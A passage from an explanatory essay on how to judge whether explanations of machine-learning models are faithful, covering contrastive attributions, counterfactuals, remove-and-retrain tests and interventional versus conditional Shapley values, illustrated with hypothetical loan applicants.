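| Erasure | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Random ranking | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

In the second test, "this" determines that the next word is "mouse" rather than "mice". All three methods did worse with a contrast, and two did worse than a random ranking. Yin and Neubig found that contrast usually helped more when the deciding word was further from the prediction. In this test the deciding word came immediately before the prediction. Ordinary attributions tend to put the most weight there anyway, so their high scores may be partly due to the word's position.

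The test also assumes that the model relies on the word that determines the grammatically correct answer. If GPT-2 predicted "mouse" for some other reason, an accurate explanation would get a low score. The test is therefore closer to a plausibility check than the planted-clue test, in which the researchers had trained the model on the clue themselves.

Their user study avoided this problem because GPT-2's actual output determined the right answer. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw texts, each with two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had predicted. They made 4,000 guesses in total.

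| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Adding a contrast improved the students' accuracy at guessing the model's output by about 1.5 percentage points, a barely significant gain ($p = 0.050$). For erasure, it raised the share of explanations that the students found useful by 18 points, so their opinion of the explanations improved far more than their predictions did. The students were also guessing the same output that the explanation was about, which is easier than using an explanation to predict what a model will do with other inputs.

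### When naming a foil changes little

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, question how much difference the contrast makes in practice. They compared contrastive and ordinary explanations for RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, each in three sizes, on four text-classification datasets. They also asked people to mark the words that justified a profession in 100 biographies, with and without an alternative profession for comparison. The two kinds of explanation largely agreed for both models and people, and the models' explanations matched the human ones equally well in either form. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain contrastively.

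This is evidence against the claim that contrast always makes explanations more human, but it doesn't show that the foil is irrelevant to accuracy. Ordinary and contrastive explanations will agree whenever the same words separate the fact from most of the alternatives. They can still differ a lot for particular pairs, such as paralegal and attorney, even when they agree closely overall. Jacovi and colleagues also noticed that when they highlighted words without naming a foil, the result usually matched one of their contrastive explanations. They suggest that an ordinary explanation may have an unstated foil.

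Researchers now apply the approach to newer models, where a sensible foil can be hard to find. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines the failures of Qwen3 language models on realistic benchmarks. Where an answer goes wrong, the researchers search the model's ten most likely tokens for one that would plausibly have led to a better answer. If they find none, they search the top ten of a stronger Qwen3 model, and if that fails too, they choose a token by hand. An explanation can correctly describe the gap between two tokens wherever the foil came from, but if the model gave the foil very little probability, the explanation may reveal little about how the model could have avoided the mistake.

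### When the reader has another foil in mind

Everyday explanations usually leave the foil out, but most researchers in Miller's survey think people are good at inferring it in conversation. Readers of a model's explanation may not be able to infer it, because the method can use a foil they would never think of. SHAP, for example, compares an output with the model's average prediction, whereas a rejected applicant is probably thinking of an approval.

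Suppose the new lender tells Ben, "We denied your application because of your high debt ratio", and means "rather than sending it to a reviewer". Ben takes this to mean "rather than approving it" and concludes that his missed payment didn't matter. To find the error, we can add the lender's intended alternative to the sentence and check the result against the scores. "We denied you rather than sending you to a reviewer because of your high debt ratio" is true, so the lender's explanation was accurate but badly communicated. If the lender had cited the missed payment instead, with the same alternative in mind, the explanation would have been inaccurate about the model, however Ben understood it.

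Harding and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their theory of explanation. They treat a "because" statement as a claim about what caused the fact, which is true or false regardless of who hears it. How much a listener learns from it depends on what they already know. In the definitions in Miller's 2018 paper, a contrastive cause likewise depends only on the causal situation, while a contrastive *explanation* also depends on the listener's knowledge.

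But the lender can't use this distinction to excuse every misunderstanding. If it had no particular foil in mind, its explanation is incomplete and can't be checked, so the lender can't claim that it was accurate for some foil or other. The lender could also deliberately choose a convenient foil. If it always compared denials with reviews, it could give every applicant a true explanation without ever mentioning that missed payments count against them. The right comparison depends on what the applicant wants to know, so we can't determine it from the scores.

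One solution is to find out which alternative the person has in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes an experiment that compared foils based on a prediction of the person's answer, foils that people entered themselves, and random foils. As the title indicates, explanations that anticipated people's mistakes could help them make better decisions themselves. A lender that can't ask Ben what he has in mind could answer both questions by telling him that his debt ratio is why he didn't get a review, and that he would need to fix both that and the missed payment to be approved.

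## Is a counterfactual accurate simply because it flips the prediction?

The new lender could tell Ben that it would have approved him with a lower debt ratio and no missed payment. Anyone with access to its program can check this by entering the changed record. A valid counterfactual gives the model's output for the actual input and for a changed one, and running the model on each input confirms both outputs. So there is a good case that validity is enough to make a counterfactual accurate.

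Feature attributions are harder to check than counterfactuals. "The missed payment contributed 0.4 to your score" depends on a reference value or a fitted approximation, so you can't check it with a single run of the model. A valid counterfactual has full fidelity by construction, because the search uses the model itself rather than a simplified copy. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, but they don't think full fidelity is enough to make a counterfactual faithful.

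### Claims that a run of the model can settle

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, call a claim "directly model-verifiable" if running the model on a particular input would determine whether it is true. For example, "The lender would approve this record" is directly model-verifiable, but "The postcode is the third most important feature" is not, because its truth also depends on how we define importance.

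The FAX system is built around this distinction. A language model drafts an explanation of another model using tools such as SHAP, then splits the draft into separate claims. It tests the doubtful claims by editing the input or searching for a counterfactual, and runs the other model to see what happens. It corrects the claims that fail, or leaves them out of the final explanation if it can't.

Kim and colleagues tested FAX on programs they had trained to play Crafter, an open-world game. The programs had different goals; for example, one earned extra reward for finding diamonds, and another lost reward for attacking monsters. For each explanation, an evaluator (also a language model) made five predictions about what the program would do in an edited situation, and the researchers ran the program to see which were right.

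With FAX, 46% of the predictions were correct, compared with 17% for the same procedure without the tests and 14% for a language model with no tools. Yet the evaluator rated all three kinds of explanation between 0.85 and 0.90 out of 1 for informativeness. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without running the program didn't help. When both methods started from identical drafts, FAX scored 22 percentage points higher than reflection.

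This is good evidence that checking claims against the model improves explanations, but the evaluation had limits. No people took part, and each explanation was tested on predictions based on its own claims, so the test might have been easier for an explanation that made a few simple claims. FAX also made more queries to the program, and the researchers did not test the language model with the same number of extra queries when those queries weren't aimed at particular claims.

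Running the model can also test a different claim from the one the explanation makes. FAX counts a claim as refuted if, for example, removing a supposedly critical feature leaves the decision unchanged. This test would wrongly reject both of the original lender's reasons for denying Ben, because changing either one alone leaves the decision the same.

According to Kim and colleagues, a valid counterfactual shows that a particular edit changes the model's decision, but not that the edited features were the only cause or that the model follows the same rule for other inputs.

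### Changes that did no work

The original lender could tell Ana, "If you had not missed a payment and had lived in a different postcode, we would have approved you." The changed record scores 0.2, so the counterfactual is valid and the sentence is true. But Ana would probably conclude, wrongly, that her postcode counted against her.

To find the superfluous change, we can undo part of the edit. The lender still approves her if we restore only the postcode flag, but denies her if we restore only the missed payment. With two changed features there are only these two partial edits to test, but with ten there are 1,022, because any combination of the changes might be enough without the rest.

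A counterfactual must therefore be minimal as well as valid before we can read each of its changes as a reason for the decision. This is one reason to search for a small change. Wachter and colleagues' distance would rule out Ana's change of postcode, because the record that changes only $M$ is closer to her own.

### One approved record fits many models

White and d'Avila Garcez raise a problem that remains even when every change in a counterfactual is needed to flip the prediction. In their example, a bank denies a loan to Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate with an income of $32,000. The bank's model would approve the same record with an income of $35,000, so that record is his counterfactual.

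We learn very little about the model from this. Increases in his income might have no effect until it reaches exactly $35,000, or the model might approve him at $34,000 if he also enrolled on an MBA. The table below adds two more possibilities.

| Model's rule for approval | $32,000 | $33,000 | $34,000 and an MBA | $35,000 | $36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold: $35,000 or more | deny | deny | deny | approve | approve |
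| MBA rule: $35,000 or more, or $34,000 or more with an MBA | deny | deny | approve | approve | approve |
| Low threshold: $33,000 or more | deny | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| Pocket: $35,000 to $35,100, or $50,000 or more | deny | deny | deny | approve | deny |

"With an income of $35,000, you would have been approved" is true of all four models. White and d'Avila Garcez object that a counterfactual instance doesn't show how important each cause is, how the output changes as a cause changes, or how causes interact, and that it may leave out important causes. They compare explaining a model this way to doing physics by listing what would have happened in particular cases, without looking for the equations that govern those cases.

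CLEAR follows Woodward in requiring an explanation to include an equation that relates the features to the output, at least for inputs near the one being explained. It fits this equation much as LIME does, but it also searches for actual counterfactual instances, adds them to the data for the fit, and reports how far the equation's estimates are from the model's real outputs.

In one example, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. CLEAR found that changing the person's marital status to "married" would raise that probability to 0.57. CLEAR's equation estimated 0.61, an error of 0.04.

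In this example, the counterfactual instance was exactly right about the network because CLEAR had run the network on it. The equation covered many more cases but was slightly wrong about this one. Its errors could be larger elsewhere, since the counterfactual was part of the data CLEAR used to fit the equation.

White and d'Avila Garcez recognise that an accurate equation may also be too complicated for a bank's customers. They suggest giving the full equation to data scientists and telling customers only which features had the most effect.

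Their objection shows that a counterfactual is incomplete, not that it is false. Jones would be wrong to infer the bank's rule from one approved record, but the bank told him only about that record. The bank could also tell him much more without giving him an equation. If it added that he would have been approved at $34,000 with an MBA, he could rule out both the simple threshold and the pocket.

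### When the counterfactual is supposed to be the nearest

Banks and researchers often claim that a changed record would get a different decision and that it is the *closest* one that would. According to Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, the second claim covers a whole region. If $x$ is the original input and $x'$ is its nearest counterfactual, every input closer to $x$ than $x'$ is must get the same output as $x$.

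The claim that a counterfactual is the nearest one can be the most useful part of the explanation. Ben's nearest counterfactual from the original lender changes both his missed payment and his debt ratio. If it really is the nearest, no single change would have got him approved, and fixing only one problem would have wasted his effort. A counterfactual that is merely valid doesn't rule out that one change would have been enough.

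Dasgupta and colleagues propose testing the claim with a measure that they call sufficiency. It differs from the measures of the same name that rely on erasing features or fixing their values. Let $C_x$ be the region that the explanation covers, here all the inputs closer to $x$ than its counterfactual. Then the sufficiency of the explanation is

$$m^s(x) = \Pr_{z \sim \mu}\left(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \in C_x\right),$$

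where $f$ is the model and $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs that it meets in practice. In words, it is the share of inputs in the region that get the same decision as $x$.

Suppose only Jones's income can change. The region then runs from $29,000 to $35,000. The simple threshold denies everyone in it, so the sufficiency is 100%. The low threshold denies only those below $33,000, so $35,000 is not the nearest counterfactual, and the sufficiency is 67% if incomes are evenly spread over the region.

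If education can change too, the answer for the MBA rule depends on the distance measure. An MBA plus an extra $2,000 of income is a smaller change than an extra $3,000 only if the measure counts the MBA as a smaller change than $1,000 of income.

A high sufficiency score doesn't prove that no closer change would work. If only 1% of applicants in the region earned $33,000 or more, the low threshold would score 99%, but Jones could still have been approved with a third of the raise the bank mentioned. The score is useful for estimating how often the claim fails for real applicants, but a single closer approval makes the claim false.

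Dasgupta and colleagues also measure consistency, or how often inputs with the same explanation get the same output. Counterfactuals automatically pass this test when only two decisions are possible. If two people get the same approved record as their counterfactual, the model must have denied them both.

Search methods often can't guarantee that the counterfactual they find is the nearest one. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *strong* counterfactuals, which are the nearest inputs with a different output, from *weak* ones, which are any inputs with a different output. Practical methods usually start from the original input and search nearby, for example by following the model's gradient, and stop when the prediction flips. This guarantees only a weak counterfactual, because there may be a closer one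 in a direction the search didn't try.

We can find the original lender's nearest counterfactuals by checking all 16 possible records, so Günther and colleagues' claim that no practical implementation guarantees a strong counterfactual is too sweeping for very small models. But for a large model, a bank should say "the closest change we found" unless it can prove that nothing is closer.

### What one counterfactual reveals about the rest of the model

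Günther and colleagues use the same distinction to prove how much we can learn from a counterfactual about a model's other decisions. They start with the set $\mathcal{F}$ of all functions the model might be, given what we already know about it. Once we see the model's output for an input $x_0$, we can discard the functions that give a different output for $x_0$, leaving $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. We then see the explanation and discard the functions for which it would be false, leaving $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$.

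An explanation is *non-trivial* if it removes at least one function. Merely repeating the model's output would be perfectly faithful, for example, but trivial. To be *informative*, an explanation must also make the set less complex, according to a standard measure called Rademacher complexity:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1 g(z_1) + \dots + \sigma_n g(z_n)}{n}\right].$$

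To calculate it, we pick $n$ inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ at random and flip a coin to give each $z_i$ a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1. We then find the function in the set that best matches these labels, and average the quality of the best match over many repetitions. If the set can match any random labels, we learn nothing about the model's decisions on those inputs from knowing that the model belongs to the set.

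They prove three results about counterfactuals:

- **Weak counterfactuals are not informative if the model could be very complex.** This holds when all we know is that the model is a continuous function, a differentiable function or a decision tree of any depth.
- **Weak counterfactuals can be informative if the model is simple.** One case is a decision tree with a limited depth. Another is a function whose score can't change faster than a known rate, as long as the explanation includes the score of the counterfactual.
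- **Strong counterfactuals are informative even if the model could be very complex.**

The negative result follows from the flexibility of the set. For any labels on the $n$ random inputs, a very flexible set contains a function that matches them and also gives the right output for the counterfactual, because fitting one more point is no harder. Knowing that Jones would be approved at $35,000 therefore leaves every pattern of decisions on the other inputs possible.

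A limit on complexity changes this. A decision tree that applies at most two yes/no tests to each record has at most four end points, each with one decision. Jones's record uses one and his counterfactual another, so at most two are left to fit everyone else.

Similarly, suppose the bank approves positive scores, Jones's counterfactual scores 0.2, and a $1,000 change in income can't change the score by more than 0.1. The model must then approve every income between $33,000 and $37,000 if nothing else changes. Of the four models in the table, only the one with the low threshold does. Strong counterfactuals don't need such a limit because they determine the model's decision for every input within some distance of $x_0$.

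Günther and colleagues conclude that people can't deduce anything tangible from current local explanations unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. This conclusion goes further than the theorem. Even a weak counterfactual rules out every model that would deny Jones at $35,000, and if he expects to earn exactly that next year, it answers his question. The theorem matters more to an auditor who wants to use a few explanations to predict how the bank will treat other people. Günther and colleagues expect this objection, but they think it is hard or even impossible to judge an explanation method formally by considering each explanation in isolation.

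### Flips in isolated pockets

The pocket model in the table shows how the theorem could matter to Jones too. If he reads his counterfactual as "you need at least $35,000" and gets a raise to $36,000, the bank will turn him down again. The counterfactual was valid, and also the nearest if only income can change, but even a strong counterfactual doesn't guarantee anything about the inputs beyond it.

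A flexible model can have pockets like this where few or no training examples constrain it. They are easy to miss because the search stops as soon as it finds one. The bank could check for one by also running its model at $36,000, $37,000 and $40,000. Günther and colleagues similarly suggest reporting explanations for a region around an input instead of one point.

The problem is easier to see with images. Altmeyer and colleagues trained a simple network that recognised handwritten digits with more than 90% accuracy. They took an image of a nine and used three methods to find a counterfactual that the network would classify as a seven. The network was highly confident that each of the three new images was a seven.

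- The method of Wachter and colleagues, which looks for the smallest change, returned an image that was almost indistinguishable from the original nine.
- A method by Schut and colleagues, which looks for inputs that the network is sure about, returned something that looked like an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to fool a model.
- REVISE, which uses a second network that has learned what digits look like, returned a much more convincing seven.

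The altered nine is still an accurate counterfactual, because the network does classify it as a seven, and its developers should want to know that. But it would mislead someone who took it as an illustration of how the network recognises ordinary sevens. The convincing seven has the opposite problem. Its appearance depends partly on the second network, so a person looking at it might attribute to the classifier what only the second network has learned.

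Günther and colleagues cite work by Slack and others showing that a provider who wants to mislead people can manipulate many local explanation methods, including counterfactual ones.

### Choosing the counterfactual that fits what the model has learned

All three sevens are valid, so we can't use validity to decide which one explains the network best. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition of faithfulness, which requires a counterfactual to be consistent with what the model has learned about the data. For the digits, the counterfactual should match what the network has learned about sevens, whether or not it looks like a seven to us.

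To find out what that is, they treat the classifier as if it could also generate inputs. They define an input's energy for a class as the negative of the network's raw score for that class, so a high score means low energy. They then start from random inputs and repeatedly nudge them towards lower energy, adding a little noise at each step. The resulting samples show what kinds of inputs the network scores highly for the class.

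The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual $x'$ is its average distance from these samples:

$$\text{unfaith}(x') = \frac{1}{|\hat{X}|}\sum_{x \in \hat{X}} \text{dist}(x', x).$$

Here $\hat{X}$ is the set of samples for the class we want. Replacing the samples with real training examples of that class gives a measure of how realistic the counterfactual is. (Altmeyer and colleagues call realism "plausibility", but it is not the same as being convincing to people.)

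Their search method, ECCCo, minimises a sum of four terms:

$$L(x', y^+) + \lambda_1\,\text{cost}(x') + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{E}(x' \mid y^+) + \lambda_3\,\Omega(x').$$

The first term is small when the model gives $x'$ the desired class $y^+$, and the second penalises distance from the original input. The third is the energy, which pulls $x'$ towards what the model has learned about the class. The fourth penalises uncertainty. It uses held-out data to work out which classes the input could reasonably belong to, and is larger when there are many such classes. The $\lambda$ values weight the penalties.

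The table shows some of their results on California housing data. They used a group of ordinary neural networks and a group of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic data as well as classify it. ECCCo+ is a version of ECCCo that searches only along the main directions in which the data vary. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Distance from real data | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness | Distance from real data |
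|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Schut and colleagues | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

For the ordinary networks, REVISE produced the most realistic counterfactuals but was only slightly more faithful than the method of Wachter and colleagues. ECCCo was the most faithful and the least realistic, which suggests that these networks hadn't learned what the data look like. For the joint energy models, which had learned more about the data, the faithful counterfactuals were also fairly realistic, and REVISE was about as faithful as ECCCo. On the simple digit network, ECCCo was only marginally more faithful than the method of Wachter and colleagues (0.243 against 0.247, where lower is better).

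ECCCo leads partly because it minimises energy and the measure gives better scores to counterfactuals closer to low-energy samples. The results therefore show that the search works as designed, but not that the definition is right. An ordinary classifier is trained to separate classes, so its scores need not reflect what a typical member of a class looks like.

Ana's case shows how poorly the measure can fit her question. We can use the original lender's score as the energy for approval and count changed answers as distance. Her record without the missed payment is then an average of 1.82 changes away from the samples. Adding a long credit history lowers the average to 1.72. The second record does better on the measure because the lender gives it a lower score, even though she didn't need a longer credit history to get approved.

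Altmeyer and colleagues found the same tension in their experiments, where counterfactuals closer to the original input tended to be less faithful by their measure. A close counterfactual shows what would have been enough to change this decision, while a low-energy one shows what counts as a clear case of the other class under the model. Ana's shorter counterfactual is not inaccurate just because it doesn't show such a case.

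Their measure also has practical limits. It needs the model's gradients, so it can't evaluate decision trees, and, like the original definition of a counterfactual, it depends on which distance function someone chooses.

### Naming what changed in a picture

With images, a counterfactual can flip the prediction and still come with a false description of what changed. The bank knows that it changed Jones's income, but a program that edits a photograph may alter several things at once. To support the claim that railway tracks made a classifier predict "freight car", the edit has to change the tracks as well as flip the prediction.

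Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, check both. Their method converts an image into a list of numbers, uses a dictionary of directions that are supposed to correspond to visual features, and moves the image along one of them. An image generator then turns the result back into a picture. Before they count a flip as verified, it has to pass three checks:

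1. A simple approximation of the classifier predicts that the edit will change the decision.
2. The real classifier changes its decision when it sees the edited picture.
3. Converting the picture back into numbers shows that the intended feature moved in the intended direction.

The first check only saves time by ruling out edits that probably won't work. The second establishes validity, and the third tests whether the edit made the change its label describes.

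Bender and colleagues used this to find out what a classifier relied on to tell freight cars from passenger cars. One direction, labelled "tracks", produced 40 verified flips. They then trained the classifier further on edited pictures that kept their original labels, so that it would rely less on that feature. Its accuracy, averaged over groups of pictures with and without the feature, rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. This small improvement is some evidence that the feature had been causing some of the classifier's errors.

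The labels came from an automatic method, and some were wrong or too vague. When Bender and colleagues compared the pictures before and after each edit, they found that the direction labelled "bin" changed the body of the railway car. The one labelled "tracks" corresponded to a central view down a receding track, not to rails anywhere in the picture. All of these flips had passed the three checks, so the checks alone wouldn't have caught a bad label.

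The third check also does not show that the edit changed *only* the intended feature. If the edit altered the paint on the car too, the paint might have caused the flip. The edit would then fail Woodward's condition that an intervention must affect the outcome only through the variable it is meant to change. Bender and colleagues treat their numerical measures of counterfactual quality as necessary but not sufficient, and they also inspect the images and consider whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier.

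## Should an explanation be tested on inputs that could never occur?

Suppose a third lender gets reports from two credit agencies, A and B, on whether an applicant has missed a payment. Both agencies copy the same record, so their reports always agree. Half of all applicants have missed a payment. The lender's model outputs 1 (deny) if agency A reports a missed payment and 0 (approve) if it doesn't. The model never uses agency B's report.

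Nobody could discover this from real applications, because a model that used only agency B's report would give the same output for all of them. To tell the two models apart by their outputs, we have to enter a record in which the agencies disagree, and no real applicant has such a record. Many tests of explanations use made-up inputs like this, such as a sentence with words deleted or an image with part greyed out.

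Testing an explanation on inputs that could never occur is harmless for a one-line rule but riskier for a neural network. Training shapes the network's outputs only for inputs like those in the training data. On other inputs, called out-of-distribution, the network can behave erratically, as the isolated pockets of approval showed. If the score falls when we delete a word, the word may have been important, or the model may be responding oddly to a strange sentence.

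### Retraining after the pixels are gone

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that correctly classified 76.68% of the test photographs in the ImageNet collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, so the original network failed largely because the pictures were unfamiliar.

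Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), therefore retrains the network before judging an explanation method:

1. Use the method to rank the pixels in every training and test image by importance.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of the total, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the changed training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the changed test images. A larger fall means a better ranking.

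Rankings from the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random ones on all three image collections tested. The same methods had appeared to work when the model was not retrained. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better than random. Both add noise to an image several times and combine the resulting heat-maps. SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance.

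### Why retraining explains a different model

ROAR would give the wrong result for the third lender's model. If we delete agency A's report from all the records and retrain, the new model can make the same decisions using agency B's report. Accuracy doesn't fall, so agency A's report looks unimportant, even though the original model used nothing else.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the explanations came from, and that duplicated information can hide a feature's importance. They remove pixels in stages so that accuracy drops when the last copy of the information disappears. For the lender, this would show that the model needs at least one of the two reports, but not which one it used.

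Hooker et al. also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the right answer. They removed features in the order of the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly when the model wasn't retrained, but when it was, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They concluded that the test without retraining had given a good score to a completely incorrect ranking.

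But the formula that generated the data suggests another reading. All 16 features contained the same random noise, so a linear model trained on all of them could use the uninformative features to cancel the noise in the informative ones. Removing the uninformative features would then hurt the model because it relied on them. The ranking was wrong about which features carry information about the answer, but the original model did need the top-ranked features.

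Retraining therefore reveals more about the information in the data than about a particular model. Shanklin and colleagues leave tests that change the model out of their framework, and treat out-of-distribution inputs as a problem with the evaluation procedure. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) identified another weakness, that ROAR and a related test called ROAD consistently favour blurry heat-maps.

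### Training a model to expect missing words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with Hooker and colleagues about what the problem is. They think a particular trained model's score clearly fell because replacing the features changed its prediction. A model trained on inputs like the changed one would be a different model.

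Their own objection is that readers take a list of important words to show what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any in the data, the output may depend on accidents such as the network's random starting weights. In their example, a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, we replace it with a special "mask" token that never appeared in training. The model learned nothing about that token, so its score for the token is largely arbitrary, and the word's measured importance depends on that score.

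They found that the method of removal mattered a lot. When they removed the same randomly chosen words from a set of film reviews in five ways, the accuracy of BERT, an early language model, differed by as much as 10 percentage points between two of them. The importance of the words can't explain this difference, because the words were the same.

Their solution is to train the model on incomplete texts from the start. For each training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this reduced accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points but improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the method of removing words made almost no difference.

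It also changed the explanations' scores. Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words for each text and kept the set that scored best.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Training with missing words |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: fall in confidence when the named words are removed (comprehensiveness) | 55.8 points | 31.6 points |
| SNLI: fall in confidence when only the named words are kept (sufficiency) | −1.5 points | 15.4 points |

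The negative number means that the ordinary models were slightly more confident after losing at least half the text. Hase and colleagues think it is easier to find a set of words that pushes a model's confidence to an extreme when the inputs are unfamiliar. This plausibly explains the gap, but the new training may also have changed what the models relied on. A model trained to answer from whatever words are left may depend less on any one of them.

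This solution works for a developer who trains a model this way and then uses it. It doesn't help an auditor who has to explain an existing model, because retraining would again produce a different one.

The auditor could instead keep the changed inputs realistic, as Gat and colleagues did with restaurant reviews and Bender and colleagues with photographs. But realistic edits can't separate features that always occur together. If we change agency A's report, we have to change agency B's as well to keep the record realistic, so we still can't tell which one the model uses.

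### True to the model or true to the data

Shapley values raise the same problem, because when we add features one at a time, something has to stand in for those that are still unknown. If $x_S$ are the known values, there are two common ways to average over the rest:

$$\text{by intervention: } v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\right], \qquad \text{by conditioning: } v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

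We can fix the known features and draw the others from the whole population, even if the combination is impossible (intervention), or draw the others only from people who share the known values (conditioning).

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the two using an example with the same structure as the third lender. Suppose both agencies report a missed payment for an applicant.

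| Reports known | Average output by intervention | Average output by conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when we know agency B's report alone. With intervention, agency A's report is still equally likely to be yes or no, so the average output is 0.5. With conditioning, agency A must agree with agency B, so the output is always 1.

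If we compute Shapley values by intervention, agency A's report adds 0.5 whether we add it first or second, and agency B's adds nothing, so their values are 0.5 and 0. If we compute them by conditioning, whichever report we add first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each report a value of 0.25, although the model never uses agency B's report.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that intervention is the right method. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the computer. The numbers cause the output, regardless of what causes the features, and we can change one number without changing the others. So we can calculate an interventional value without a theory of why applicants miss payments.

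The original SHAP paper defined its values by conditioning but approximated them by intervention, because conditional averages were hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the definition should have used intervention too, and they warn against "improving" the software to match the definition more closely.

Another odd property of conditional values is that they can change even when the model doesn't. Suppose we add a third agency that copies the same record, but the lender never receives its report. Each agency's report would then have a conditional value of about 0.17, so agency A's value would fall.

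Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found this kind of effect with real data in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). The interventional value of BMI was zero. When they included BMI in the conditional calculation, it received some of the credit and the other features generally received less.

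### What conditioning is good for

Chen and colleagues think the right method depends on what the explanation is for. They recommend intervention for people who want explanations that are "true to the model", such as rejected loan applicants, and conditioning for people who want explanations that are "true to the data", such as biologists looking for the genes that affect a disease.

For the loan case, they trained a model to predict default on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set them to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model like theirs, a feature's interventional value is the change in the score from setting that feature to its average.

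For the biology case, Chen and colleagues used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their model tended to use one gene from a group of correlated genes, and not always the right one. The conditional values spread the credit over the group, and ranking by them recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist deciding which genes to test would prefer this ranking, because she cares about the disease and many different models could fit the data equally well. Chen and colleagues note that she could also switch to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and then use interventional values.

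According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland object to interventional values as descriptions of a model because these values depend on combinations of features that never occur, and can be implausibly large when features are highly correlated. Suppose the third lender's model were $100A - 99B$, where $A$ and $B$ are each 1 if the corresponding agency reports a missed payment. The model would still output 1 or 0 for every real applicant. But for someone with two bad reports, the interventional values would be 50 and −49.5, while the conditional values would still be 0.25 each.

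The large numbers describe the formula correctly, and they would matter if one agency ever made a mistake. If only agency A reported a missed payment, the output would jump to 100, and someone checking whether the model is safe to keep using should want to know that. But an applicant told that agency B's report counted 49.5 points in her favour would be badly misled about her own case, because a missed payment never helps a real applicant.

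Interventional and conditional values measure different things, so I would not choose between the methods by which numbers look more sensible. An interventional value measures how the output changes when someone changes an input, while a conditional value measures how much learning a feature's value changes the output we should expect. Only the interventional value supports the claim that the model *used* the feature.

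The original lender's postcode flag shows why both conditional and interventional values can be useful. If people in flagged postcodes miss payments more often, the flag's conditional value will be nonzero even though its interventional value is zero. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination would want to know that postcode predicts the lender's decisions, even though the lender doesn't use it. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values for this, though they note that simply checking for correlations would also work.

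Conditional values are also harder to calculate. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that they require an estimate of how the features depend on one another, so an error in that estimate can make the explanation wrong even if the model is simple. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a way to combine the two kinds of value.

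### When changing one feature changes another

Features can also be linked because one causes another. A better job usually raises someone's income, and a higher income usually raises their savings. So if a lender tells an applicant what would have happened with a higher income, it has to decide whether their job and savings would have been different too.

von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give a numerical example that we can adapt to this case. Suppose that

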